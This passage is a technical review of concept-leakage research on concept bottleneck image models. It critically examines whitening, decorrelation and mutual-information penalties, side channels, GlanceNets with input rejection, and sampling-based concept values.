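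*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced a layer that replaces batch normalization, which gives every unit in an image network a similar mean and spread. The new layer does this and also removes the correlations between units, which is called whitening. It then rotates the result so that each named concept has its own axis, along which example images of that concept take the largest values. Any remaining axes are unnamed but also whitened. Chen and colleagues wanted to show how a network learns concepts from layer to layer, and they report that the new layer does not reduce accuracy.

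Whitening is the wrong goal when the true concepts are correlated. Black wings and black tails often occur together, so accurate values for the two concepts should be correlated too, and stopping leakage does not require removing that correlation. If the true concepts have a correlation of 0.8, the closest uncorrelated values that linear mixing can produce each have a correlation of 0.89 with their own concept and 0.45 with the other. Both values are then less accurate, and each still carries information about the other concept.

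### Two remedies that Mahinpei and colleagues tested

Besides the sequential training described earlier, Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening and an extra unnamed unit. They tested the extra unit on their toy problem with three independent concepts, only two of which were on the concept list. They added it to the jointly trained CBM as a third soft unit, hoping it would encode the missing concept and keep that information out of the two named units. The named units still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, compared with about 0.75 without the extra unit.

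The unnamed unit predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it did not consistently align with that concept. The average is misleading because training does not fix the sign of an unnamed unit, and an AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1, since the ranking is perfect but reversed. If the ±0.4 is a standard deviation, most runs must have been far from 0.5, so the unit probably did learn the missing concept in many of them. The evidence for leakage in the named units is stronger.

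They tested whitening on handwritten digits from 1 to 6, where the label was whether the digit is less than 4. The concepts were "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They aligned two axes with the first two concepts and left out the third. In most runs, only one of the two axes matched its concept well, so they examined a run in which both did, with AUCs above 0.9. Whitening had reduced the correlations between axes as intended, but a small probe trained on the output of any single axis could still predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy, whether or not that axis had been aligned with a concept.

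Those concepts are mutually exclusive, so one concept's value legitimately carries some information about another, but that information could not explain this result. Each digit makes up about a sixth of the images, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time. Knowing only whether the digit is a 1 does not improve accuracy when the question is whether it is a 2, because "no" remains the best guess either way. The accuracy above about 83% therefore comes from leakage.

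Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons why whitening did not prevent leakage. Uncorrelated values can still depend on each other, and each axis in an image network produces a map of values, one for each region of the image. The usual checks reduce this map to a single number, so they can miss leakage in the map.

The second reason also limits what the test shows. The final linear layer of the tested network received only an average for each axis, whereas the probe received the full map, so some of the surplus never reached the label predictor. A network that whitens an earlier layer would lack this protection, because its later layers would receive the full maps. Even with the averages, the final layer's weights were misleading. The weight was 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", although both concepts matter equally to the label.

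### The concept orthogonal loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add a loss term that is meant to separate the concepts from one another. They apply it to the last layer that the concepts share, which turns image i into a list of numbers qᵢ. The loss uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

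- d₁ adds up the cosine similarity of qᵢ and qⱼ over all pairs of images in a batch and all concepts on which the two images agree.
- d₂ adds up the same similarity over all concepts on which they differ.
- The loss is (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|, where λ sets the weight of the second part.

Training makes the representations of images with the same concept value similar and brings those of images with different values closer to orthogonal. The researchers want d₁ to approach 1, which implies that d₁ is an average, although their formula uses a sum.

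However, the formula compares whole images, using one list of numbers for all the concepts, rather than comparing one concept with another. If two birds have the same wing colour but different beaks, the wing term draws their lists together and the beak term pushes them apart. The net effect depends on how many concepts the birds share. Birds of one species share most attributes, so the loss may mainly group photographs by species. This grouping could help the model predict the concepts, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the value for "black wings" from encoding the beak.

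Concept accuracy on CUB rose with the new loss, from 93.2% to 96.4% in a joint CBM and from 94.2% to 96.8% in the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues. It also rose from 96.6% to 97.2% in an independently trained CBM, where the label loss never affects the concept predictor, so the new loss can evidently improve concept accuracy for reasons other than reduced task leakage. Parisini and colleagues also showed that leakage can occur even with perfect concept accuracy.

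In the closest thing to a leakage test, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou rounded their model's soft concept values to hard values of 0 or 1 at test time. During training, this model also predicts the label directly from the shared layer. Rounding reduced label accuracy on CUB from 83.6% to 83.0% without the orthogonal loss and from 84.1% to 84.0% with it, so the label predictor hardly used the fine differences between soft values. However, CUB has a rich list of bird attributes, which leaves a model little to gain from leakage. The researchers did not test whether one concept's value could predict another concept, and they acknowledge that they used accuracy to judge leakage.

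### A side channel that copies the concepts

The original side-channel model of Havasi and colleagues did not penalize the unnamed units for copying the concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) tested how much copying occurs and whether three remedies can stop it.

Their image network splits at its last layer into named concepts and a side channel of up to 64 units. During training, the label predictor receives the true concepts together with the side channel, and the label loss adjusts the network only through the side channel. The label predictor therefore never learns to use extra information encoded in soft concept values. This design rules out leakage inside the concepts and lets the researchers study copying separately, but their results do not show whether the remedies would stop a jointly trained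 CBM from leaking through its concepts.

**Iterative normalization** whitens the concepts and the side channel together. The values for a batch of images form a matrix X with one row per image and one column per unit. The layer computes

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

where μ holds the average of each unit, and D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The eigenvectors are the independent directions along which the data vary, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Dividing by the square root of each eigenvalue gives every direction the same variance, which leaves no covariance between units. For a concept c and an unnamed unit r, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and with a covariance of 0.8, the new side-channel value is 1.49r − 0.75c and the new concept value is 1.49c − 0.75r. These two new values are uncorrelated, but the new side-channel value still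 has a correlation of 0.45 with the original c. The layer approaches the full solution in small steps, and the researchers can stop early, for example after two steps, because complete whitening can make training unstable.

**The cross-covariance penalty** leaves the architecture alone and adds a term to the loss. With C for the concept values and R for the side-channel values of b images, it uses

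Cov = (1/b) CᵀR and L = Σ (Covᵢⱼ)², summed over i ≠ j

Each entry of Cov pairs one concept with one unnamed unit, and is a covariance if the values have been centred on their means. Unlike iterative normalization, this penalty does not affect correlations among the concepts. The condition i ≠ j exempts pairs with matching numbers, so the first unnamed unit could copy the first concept without penalty. The condition would make sense if a set of units were compared with itself, because the entries with i = j would then be variances. It is odd between two different sets, and the printed formula may not match the code.

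A more basic weakness of both methods is that zero covariance does not imply independence. Suppose an unnamed unit r is 0 whenever a concept c is 0, and is +1 or −1 with equal chance whenever c is 1. The averages of r and of c times r are both 0, so the covariance is 0. Yet r determines c completely, because r² = c. Such a unit can help even a linear label predictor. For example, if c is "black wings" and r is +1 for half of the black-winged species and −1 for the other half, r indicates which half a bird belongs to as well as whether its wings are black.

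Many such codes are possible on CUB. A unit with one value per species is a list of 200 numbers. Requiring zero covariance with all 112 voted attributes places 112 linear conditions on that list, so it can still vary in at least 88 dimensions. One unit could therefore give nearly every species its own number, and so reveal all the attributes, while having zero covariance with each of them.

**The mutual-information penalty** addresses this weakness, since mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent. Mahinpei and colleagues had recommended minimising it between the units of a concept layer, provided that the concepts themselves are believed to be independent. It is hard to compute for networks, so Zabounidis and colleagues use an estimate called CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. A second network, q(r | c), learns to predict the side channel from the concepts.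 The penalty is

L = E[log q(r | c)] for matching pairs − E[log q(r | c)] for shuffled pairs

A matching pair takes c and r from the same image, and a shuffled pair takes them from different images. If the concepts carry no information about the side channel, q does equally well on both kinds of pair and the penalty is zero. If the side channel copies the concepts, q does much better on the matching pairs. Training improves q while changing the side channel to lower the penalty.

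When q is exactly right, the penalty is at least the true mutual information. It exceeds the mutual information by the average over r of log p(r) − E[log p(r | c)], with c drawn independently of r. This excess is never negative because p(r) is the average of p(r | c) over c, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

The earlier example shows how this penalty differs from covariance. If c is 1 half the time and a little noise makes r break the pattern in 2% of cases, the covariance is still 0, but the mutual information is 0.60 nats and the CLUB penalty with a perfect q is 1.87. The bound is loose, but it pushes the model away from the copy. The guarantee fails if q is poor. For example, a q that predicted only the average of r, with a fixed spread, would miss this dependence because the average is 0 for both values of c.

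### Testing with true and random values

Zabounidis and colleagues argue that measures of dependence do not show how low is low enough, so they judge the remedies by three interventions:

- True concepts: they replace the predicted concepts with the correct ones.
- Random concepts: they replace them with the concepts predicted for another, randomly chosen image.
- Random side channel: they keep the predicted concepts but replace the side channel with arbitrary values.

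In each case, the metric is how often the model still predicts the original image's correct label. With a complete concept set, randomizing the concepts should reduce accuracy almost to chance, and randomizing the side channel should make little difference. Copying all the values from another image also avoids combinations that match no species in CUB.

The experiments used two datasets with complete concept sets, CUB with the voted attributes and knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). The X-ray task is to predict a four-level grade of arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. For an incomplete concept set, the experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The concepts were 20 groups of five classes each, such as trees. Knowing only the group allows 20% accuracy.

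The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and model | No intervention | True concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB: no side channel | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| CUB: side channel, no remedy | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| CUB: cross-covariance penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| CUB: iterative normalization | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| CUB: mutual-information penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
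| OAI: no side channel | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| OAI: side channel, no remedy | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| OAI: cross-covariance penalty | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| OAI: iterative normalization | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
| OAI: mutual-information penalty | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100: no side channel | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100: side channel, no remedy | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100: cross-covariance penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
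| CIFAR-100: iterative normalization | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100: mutual-information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

On CUB, the model without a remedy still classified 75% of the birds correctly when it was given another bird's concepts. Its side channel had learned to identify the species almost on its own, although the concept list was complete and left it nothing to add. Presenting those concepts as the reason for the prediction would have badly misled people.

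Testing with true concepts hardly reveals the problem. All four side-channel models scored between 93% and 96% when given these concepts, because the concepts and the side channel then correspond to the same species, so it makes little difference which one the label predictor uses. Havasi and colleagues also used true values as corrections in their tests, so their good results do not rule out this kind of copying.

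The mutual-information penalty cut the accuracy with random concepts to 19%, a much larger reduction than with the two covariance methods. Some copying evidently remained, since the model without a side channel scored 2%. The label predictor also still used the side channel. Accuracy dropped from 76% to 44% when the side channel was random, even though a complete concept list should make the side channel unnecessary. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not fully eliminate leakage.

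The X-ray results come much closer to what the researchers hoped for. With the mutual-information penalty, a random side channel lowered accuracy by only one point, and random concepts left it at 40%, almost the same as for the model without a side channel. The results also show that randomizing only the concepts is not a sufficient test. Iterative normalization had a similar accuracy of 38% with random concepts, but a random side channel lowered its accuracy by 15 points because its label predictor relied on the concepts and the side channel agreeing.

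On CIFAR-100, the covariance methods had no visible effect on the random-concept test. The counting argument from CUB may explain this, as 20 concepts place at most 20 linear conditions on a unit that can take 100 values, one for each class. The mutual-information penalty worked far better, with a measured accuracy of 8%. If the side channel encoded only which of the five classes in a group is correct, the model would be right at most 5% of the time, when the random group happened to match the true one, and the measured accuracy is close to this. With a random side channel, accuracy was 11%, the same as the model without a side channel achieved from its predicted groups.

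But accuracy with the true groups was 83%, while the groups alone allow only 20%. The other 63 points come from information in unnamed units. A successful penalty stops the side channel from repeating the concepts but leaves its other information in place, so information missing from the concept list still moves there, as it did in the original design.

### Accuracy costs and noisy concepts

The mutual-information penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by three points on CUB and five on the X-rays, compared with the side channel without a remedy, but did not lower it on CIFAR-100. The difference probably depends on what the side channel contributes. On CIFAR-100, it supplies information missing from the concepts, which the penalty allows. On CUB and the X-rays, where the concept sets are complete, it can only provide a second estimate of facts the concepts already cover. The penalty discourages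 this second estimate, which is useful when the concept predictor makes a mistake.

The size of the side channel also affected accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with true concepts, the unpenalised model and the one with the cross-covariance penalty were most accurate with about two unnamed units and less accurate with more. With the mutual-information penalty, accuracy kept rising as the side channel grew.

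Zabounidis and colleagues also trained models on the original CUB annotations, without the majority vote. These labels are so noisy that replacing predicted concepts with true ones reduced the accuracy of the model without a side channel from 47% to 37%. A concept predictor averages over many workers' mistakes, so its output may indicate the species better than a single worker's labels. The side-channel models made little use of these concepts. Random concepts lowered the accuracy of the model without a remedy only from 76% to 74%. With the mutual-information penalty, ordinary accuracy was 73%, and accuracy with random concepts was 54%. By reducing copying, the penalty made the label predictor rely more on poor concepts, and the researchers consider it harmful in this case.

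Finally, they checked which measure of dependence best predicts a model's accuracy with true concepts. On CIFAR-100 with eight unnamed units, estimated mutual information accounted for 88% of the variation and cross-correlation for 13%. The results on CUB were less clear, as cross-correlation did better with four units (70% against 8%) and mutual information did better with 64 (60% against 44%). The comparison is somewhat biased towards mutual information, because they estimated it with CLUB, which one of the compared models had been trained to reduce.

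### Objections and tests from 2025 and 2026

Debot and Marra object that separating the side channel from the concepts does not guarantee an interpretable prediction, because information unrelated to the concepts can still pass through the side channel, as on CIFAR-100. They add that the separation is unnecessary if the label predictor ignores the side channel, since the channel's contents then do not affect the prediction.

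They also give an example where separation does harm. In one kind of model, the side channel chooses a logical rule from a learned list, and the label predictor applies that rule to the concepts. If the concept list is complete, everything that helps to choose the right rule is also information about the concepts, so a side channel independent of the concepts would have to choose at random. They argue from examples, and their experiments do not include any of the three remedies. The examples do point to a gap in the remedies, since a penalty on copying limits what the side channel contains but not how much the label predictor uses it.

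Marcou and colleagues deliberately keep some dependence between the side channel and the concepts, because correcting a concept can update their model's side channel only if the two are related. They want unnamed units that are neither independent of the concepts nor copies of them. On the shortened CUB list of 22 concepts, their model exceeded 90% accuracy after users had corrected every concept, while a linear classifier given the same true concepts reached 84.9%. However, the corrections in these tests were always true, and separating useful dependence from copying would require a test such as one with random concepts.

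Corrections can also cause problems when they leave the side channel unchanged. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) measures whether correcting a concept raises the label loss. Suppose a concept predictor often mistakes black wings for white ones in bright light, and the side channel records the lighting. A label predictor trained on these outputs can learn that "white wings" in bright light may mean a crow. If a birder corrects the wings to black, the label predictor receives a combination that was rare in its training data, and its prediction may get worse.

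One experiment trained side-channel models on 80 different lists of 50 CUB attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting every concept raised the label loss by 0.0198 on average. Adding a loss term that trains the label predictor on fully corrected concepts made the label loss fall slightly instead, but in 91.2% of the orders it still rose above its uncorrected value at some point. A second term, which penalises each correction that raises the loss, reduced that share to 51.4%. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Corrections did more harm when the list of concepts left out more of what determines the species.

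Verghese and colleagues also prove that removing copies would not solve this problem in general. They construct cases in which all the information about a concept is in that concept's own value, and the side channel holds nearly all the label information that the concepts lack. Correcting the concept while keeping the side channel fixed can still increase the error by any amount, because the error also depends on how the label predictor combines the two.

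## GlanceNets: disentangled concepts and rejection of unfamiliar inputs

The decorrelation penalties change what a model learns during training, but the model then processes every input in the same way. GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2022, also guard against unfamiliar inputs at prediction time by rejecting any that look too different from the training data. A GlanceNet learns its concepts with a network that must be able to reconstruct the input from its internal values.

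### Leakage as a change of distribution

Marconato and colleagues treat an image as the product of generative factors, the properties that determine what it looks like, such as the shape, size, rotation and position of a drawn figure. In their account, leakage occurs when some factors vary in the training data while others stay fixed, and the two groups are statistically dependent. When the model then receives inputs in which the fixed factors also vary, its concept values carry information about them.

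In the GlanceNets paper's version of the digit-parity test, an ordinary CBM trained on 4s and 5s cannot detect that the other digits come from a different distribution, so it processes a 3 as if it were a 4 or a 5.

They use this account to explain why more concept labels do not stop leakage. They argue that the better a concept value matches its true concept, the more it reveals about any fixed factor that depends on that concept. But this does not explain the digit test, where the true concepts reveal nothing about parity. And if a true concept does reveal something about another factor, that information is legitimate.

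Leakage can also occur without any change in distribution. In Havasi and colleagues' example with "fur" and "tail", the inputs are the same kinds of cats and dogs during and after training.

### Disentanglement and alignment

A set of units is disentangled if each unit depends on only one generative factor, so its value stays the same when only other factors change. A unit for hair colour fails this condition if it also changes when the person tilts their head.

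Alignment is stricter than disentanglement because it also requires each unit to rise steadily or fall steadily as its factor increases. Suppose a unit depends only on an object's size, but takes high values for small and large objects and low values for medium ones. The unit is disentangled but not aligned, and a person who saw a high value could not tell whether the object was small or large. Both conditions allow several units to follow the same factor.

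These definitions describe what happens when one factor changes, so the factors can still be correlated. Alignment therefore permits the natural correlations between concepts that whitening removes.

To measure alignment, Marconato and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts the annotated factors from the units. They then check how widely each unit's weights are spread over the factors:

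alignment = 1 − Σⱼ ρⱼ Hⱼ, with Hⱼ = −Σᵢ bⱼᵢ log bⱼᵢ

Here bⱼᵢ is the share of unit j's weight that goes to factor i, ρⱼ is unit j's share of all the weight, and the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. If all of each unit's weight goes to one factor, the score is 1. With two factors and a 90 to 10 split in every unit, H is 0.47 and the score is 0.53.

The score covers only annotated factors. A unit could receive a perfect score for hair colour while also encoding the photograph's background, because the regression has no background factor to predict.

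### The architecture and the training objective

A GlanceNet is based on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reduces an image to a few units, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from them. For each unit, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single number, and the decoder receives a value drawn at random from the distribution they define.

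Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the encoder when its output distribution differs from a reference distribution called the prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match. A unit can match the prior exactly only if it ignores the image. A β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β, which controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and disentangled units (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024, *CoLiDR*).

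Marconato and colleagues cite an earlier proof that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement, and therefore add concept labels. Some of the units, the concept units, learn from these labels and feed a linear label predictor. The remaining units, which they call opaque, have no names and go only to the decoder.

The opaque units resemble a side channel, except that the label predictor never receives them. Moving information from the concept units to the opaque ones would therefore count as removal, because that information could no longer affect the label. However, the training objective does not require this move, because the decoder receives both groups of units and can use information from either.

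For an image x with label y and concept labels g, training maximises

E[log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_c)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) − γ · Ω(z, g)

where q is the encoder's distribution, z is a draw from it, and z_c is the part of z that belongs to the concept units. The first term rewards a good reconstruction and the second a correct label. The third is the KL penalty. In the last term, Ω is the usual cross-entropy loss between each concept unit, passed through a sigmoid, and its concept label, and γ sets its weight. Images without concept labels can still contribute to the other terms.

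The prior p(z | y) uses a separate normal distribution for each class instead of one for all images. The mean of each distribution is the prototype of its class, and training adjusts the prototypes together with the rest of the model.

With this choice, the average KL penalty is at least I(Z; X | Y), the information that the units carry about the image once the label is known. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from recording details of the image, but it need not increase when the encoder records the label. In the cat-and-dog example, the cat prototype could have a raw score of 4 for "fur" and the dog prototype a score of 5. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.993, so the difference changes the concept loss by only about 0.01. The label term rewards the model for leaking the label through this difference, and the KL penalty need not discourage it.

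The KL penalty also had little weight in practice. Marconato and colleagues got their best alignment with β near 1, and on one dataset they weighted the label and concept terms at 100 each.

### How a GlanceNet rejects an input

Open-set recognition is the task of noticing that an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows. GlanceNets use an existing method with two checks:

- Distance: the input's units must lie within a set distance of at least one class prototype.
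- Reconstruction: the squared difference between the input and the decoder's redrawing of it must stay below a threshold.

A GlanceNet rejects any input that fails either check. In a model trained on 4s and 5s, a 3 might land far from both prototypes. An 8 might land near one of them, but the decoder would reconstruct it poorly because it was never trained on 8s.

After training, Marconato and colleagues set each threshold to keep 95% of the training examples, with a separate distance threshold for each class. At least 90% of the training examples therefore pass both checks. A GlanceNet will probably also reject between 5% and 10% of ordinary new inputs.

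In later papers, Espinosa Zarlenga lists GlanceNets as a way to prevent leakage, whereas Verghese and colleagues list them as a way to detect it. The checks detect unfamiliar inputs, not surplus information in concept values, so a familiar photograph can pass both checks even if its concept values leak.

### Alignment compared with ordinary CBMs

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with jointly trained CBMs on three datasets. The first, dSprites, contains small black-and-white images of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position. The second, MPI3D, shows objects held by a robot arm. The third is CelebA, from which they used the ten attributes that CBMs learn best, such as black hair and eyeglasses. On each dataset, they trained models with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the images, which gave 15 comparisons.

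GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of the 15 and comparable label accuracy in 14. The alignment gap reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8 points with full concept labels, but GlanceNets had no advantage when only 1% or 10% of the images had labels.

The two kinds of model had nearly the same concept accuracy on CelebA. Alignment evidently measures something that concept accuracy misses, but it does not measure leakage. The researchers also derived the labels from the factors, for example with a fixed dividing line through the factor values on dSprites, so a model could gain little from information outside the concept list.

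The researchers gave each of these GlanceNets exactly as many units as there were annotated factors, so the models had no opaque units. The decoder had to redraw a whole face from ten concept units, so training rewarded the model for storing other details of the face in those units. In a further test on CelebA, GlanceNets with 20 or 40 units, ten of them with concept labels, were better aligned than the ten-unit version. The 40-unit model also had an extra penalty on dependence between units, so its improvement may not come from the added units alone.

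Sinha and colleagues later trained GlanceNets as a comparison for their own model. Label accuracy was within 1.5 points of a CBM's on all four datasets, and concept errors were almost equal on three. On the fourth, Animals with Attributes 2 (37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal), the GlanceNet got 44% of concept values wrong and the CBM 33%. Sinha and colleagues suggest that VAEs struggle to disentangle these photographs because there are relatively few of them and the backgrounds are cluttered. They left out the rejection step because they were not studying leakage.

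They also object to treating named concepts as generative factors. "Black hair" combines a colour with everything that makes up hair, and the same colour could appear in a beard. Two photographs that differ only in hair colour still share the type of hair, but a model with one independent unit per concept cannot represent this similarity. Their own model represents each concept as a weighted combination of many disentangled units.

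### The two leakage tests

For the leakage tests, Marconato and colleagues trained each model on images in which some factors never varied. They then froze the encoder, gave it images in which those factors did vary, and fitted a logistic regression to predict a new label from the concept units. The true concepts should not help to predict this label. With two equally common classes, the researchers define leakage as

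2 · |accuracy − ½|

This score is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect prediction. On this scale, the 69% accuracy that Mahinpei and colleagues found in the original digit-parity test would be 38%.

The first test was digit parity. In the second, the models learned the shape, size and rotation of dSprites figures near the centre of the image. The new label was whether a figure was in the bottom-left or top-right corner.

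| Test | CBM | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit parity | about 28% | about 30% | about 2% |
| Position on dSprites | 80% | 98% | Negligible |

Without the rejection step, GlanceNets leaked at least as much as CBMs. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment and disentanglement are not enough to prevent leakage. Spare units did not help either in the digit test, where the GlanceNet had eight opaque units besides its two concept units and the CBM had only two concept units. A simpler VAE with a single prior for all classes leaked about as much as the GlanceNet without rejection.

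The dSprites result also conflicts with part of their explanation for leakage. The dataset contains every combination of shape, size, rotation and position, so position is independent of the learned concepts, yet leakage was far greater than in the digit test. A later explanation by the same researchers fits better. Position never varied during training, so the encoder could not learn that the value for "size" should stay the same when a figure moves.

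The low scores with rejection depend on how the test treats rejected images, which each receive a random label that is right half the time and so adds nothing to the score. If a model accepts a fraction a of the images and these leak at a rate L, the overall score is a · L. In the digit test, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the images. Even rejecting that share at random would have cut the score from 30% to 4.5%.

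The measured 2% corresponds to leakage of about 13% among the accepted images. The accepted images may contain less information about parity than the rejected ones, perhaps because they look more like 4s and 5s, but the difference is too small to rely on. Excluding 4s and 5s, 51.5% of the standard test images are odd digits, so a classifier that always predicted "odd" would score about 3%.

On dSprites, the GlanceNet rejected almost every test image, nearly always because of poor reconstruction. With so many rejections, the score would be close to zero whatever the concept units contained. They contained enough information for a linear classifier to identify the corner with 99% accuracy, which corresponds to 98% leakage.

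This is withholding, not removal. The encoder finishes its work before the rejection step, and the surplus information remains in its output.

The tests also don't show how much of the benefit depends on the rest of the GlanceNet, because Marconato and colleagues did not include a CBM with rejection in their comparison. Researchers could build one by attaching a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs to an ordinary CBM. If the detector rejected 85% of the digits at random, the CBM's leakage would fall from 28% to about 4%.

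### Rejecting the input or suppressing part of the signal

Rejection makes sense when an input has nothing to do with the model's task, such as a photograph of a car given to a bird classifier. But some unfamiliar inputs are still usable. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a noisy X-ray that an expert can still read. The expert could correct the model's concept predictions and help it reach the right diagnosis, but a model that had rejected the X-ray would not use those corrections.

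They studied what happens when concept models do process such images. Some models represent each concept with a list of numbers that can carry extra information from the input. When the researchers added noise to bird photographs, one such model remained much less accurate than on clean photographs even after they had corrected every concept, because the corrections did not remove the extra information from the noisy image. An ordinary CBM was equally accurate on clean and noisy photographs once every concept was correct, because the corrections replaced everything its label predictor received. The same should be true of a GlanceNet that accepted the image, as its label predictor also receives only the concept values.

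Their own model, MixCEM, accepts every input but reduces the extra information when it is uncertain about a concept. It represents each concept by a fixed part plus a part that depends on the input. The second part carries the extra information and is multiplied by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability p. This factor is 0 at p = 0.5, which removes the extra information, and 0.92 at p = 0.99, which keeps most of it. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs making the model less certain, so a confident mistake would let the extra information through. On familiar inputs, MixCEM keeps the leak by design, because the extra information makes up for missing concepts.

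### Leakage on familiar inputs

Both GlanceNet tests used images unlike the training data, so they don't show what happens with familiar inputs, most of which pass the two checks and reach the label predictor. The researchers took up this case a year later. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines leakage as a failure to keep the concept units free of factors outside the concept list, which can happen whether or not the distribution changes.

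GlanceNets defines leakage for a label that depends only on factors outside the concept list. Leakage is how much higher the average log-likelihood is for the best predictor that sees the concept values than for the best predictor that ignores them. Kalampalikis and colleagues cite this definition for their own measure, which compares accuracy with the best that the true concepts allow. The two baselines agree when the true concepts carry no information about the label.

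Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage in this sense is zero if the concept units carry no information about the outside factors, and that perfectly aligned units meet this condition. In the cat-and-dog example, aligned values for "fur" and "tail" would depend only on fur and tail, so they could not distinguish two animals that both have them.

They also wrongly claim the reverse, that zero leakage implies concept units without any information about outside factors. Their argument misapplies the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which processing a signal cannot add information to it, by using it in the wrong direction. Suppose the value for "fur" reveals the colour of an animal's collar, and collar colour is unrelated to species. Leakage is zero when the label is "cat or dog", although the unit contains outside information. A low score in a test with one label, such as odd or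 even, therefore cannot show that the concept values are free of other surplus information.

The 2023 paper concludes that GlanceNets avoid leakage on familiar data because their training encourages alignment. But the proof assumes perfect alignment, and training only brings a model closer to it. The code for cats and dogs needs only a tiny difference between two concept values, so a nearly aligned model could still leak. The earlier alignment experiments don't show whether this happens, because they did not measure leakage and leaking would have done little to help the models predict the labels.

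Marconato and colleagues name other weaknesses. GlanceNets are designed to match the factors that produced the image, but a person may think in different concepts. Their example is a ripe apple, whose appearance comes from biological processes that most people know nothing about, while everyone understands the concept "red". GlanceNets also need a fair number of concept labels, ideally from the person who will use the explanations.

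They also acknowledge that GlanceNets are not sufficient when the true concepts influence one another. Heating metal changes its colour, for example, so nobody can vary the temperature alone. In 2022 they had written that GlanceNets work in practice even when the factors are not disentangled, citing the digit test as evidence. But the low leakage in that test came from rejecting most of the images, so it is weak evidence of how well the concept units handle related concepts.

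All three researchers later helped develop a leakage measure for familiar inputs. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. They then add concepts one at a time, starting with the least correlated, and at each step train two linear classifiers, one on the true values and one on the model's values. If the model's values predict the label better, the difference counts as leakage. The score is the average of these differences over all steps, rescaled so that its maximum is 1.

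This measure could test whether GlanceNets leak on ordinary inputs. Debole and colleagues applied it to CBMs that learn their concepts from vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text. They mention GlanceNets as a popular CBM variant but did not test them.

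## Sampling concepts instead of passing probabilities

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs does not change the concept values of familiar ones, so a model can still leak information through small differences between probabilities. Hard concepts remove those differences, but they also hide uncertainty, since a bird with a probability of 0.51 for "black wings" gets the same 1 as one with 0.99. Random sampling is a compromise in which the model draws a 0 or a 1 for each concept, using the probability as the chance of a 1, and repeats this many times. One draw reveals little about the exact probability, but the mix of 0s and 1s over many draws still reflects the uncertainty.

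In the cat-and-dog example, suppose the probability of "fur" is 0.99 for a cat and 0.97 for a dog. A label predictor that receives the probability can identify the animal, which gives it one bit of information if cats and dogs are equally common. A single 0-or-1 draw conveys only about 0.004 bits, because it is nearly always 1 for both animals. But with about 800 draws, the predictor can identify the animal from the share of 1s more than 95% of the time.

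Averaging the sampled concept values before passing them to the label predictor makes the concepts soft again. The hard CBMs of Havasi and colleagues, including the autoregressive one, instead pass on one sample at a time and average the resulting label predictions.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Programmers normally turn it off at prediction time, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. In this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, the network processes the same input many times, each time with different units missing. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain the network is. The method works with any network that already uses dropout. Gal and Ghahramani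 wanted to correct the overconfident predictions that ordinary networks can make on inputs far from their training data.

Lockhart and colleagues applied the method to the concept predictor in two ways. The first averages the concept probabilities from all the passes. The second turns each probability into a 0 or a 1 before averaging, so the concept value is the share of passes that gave a 1.

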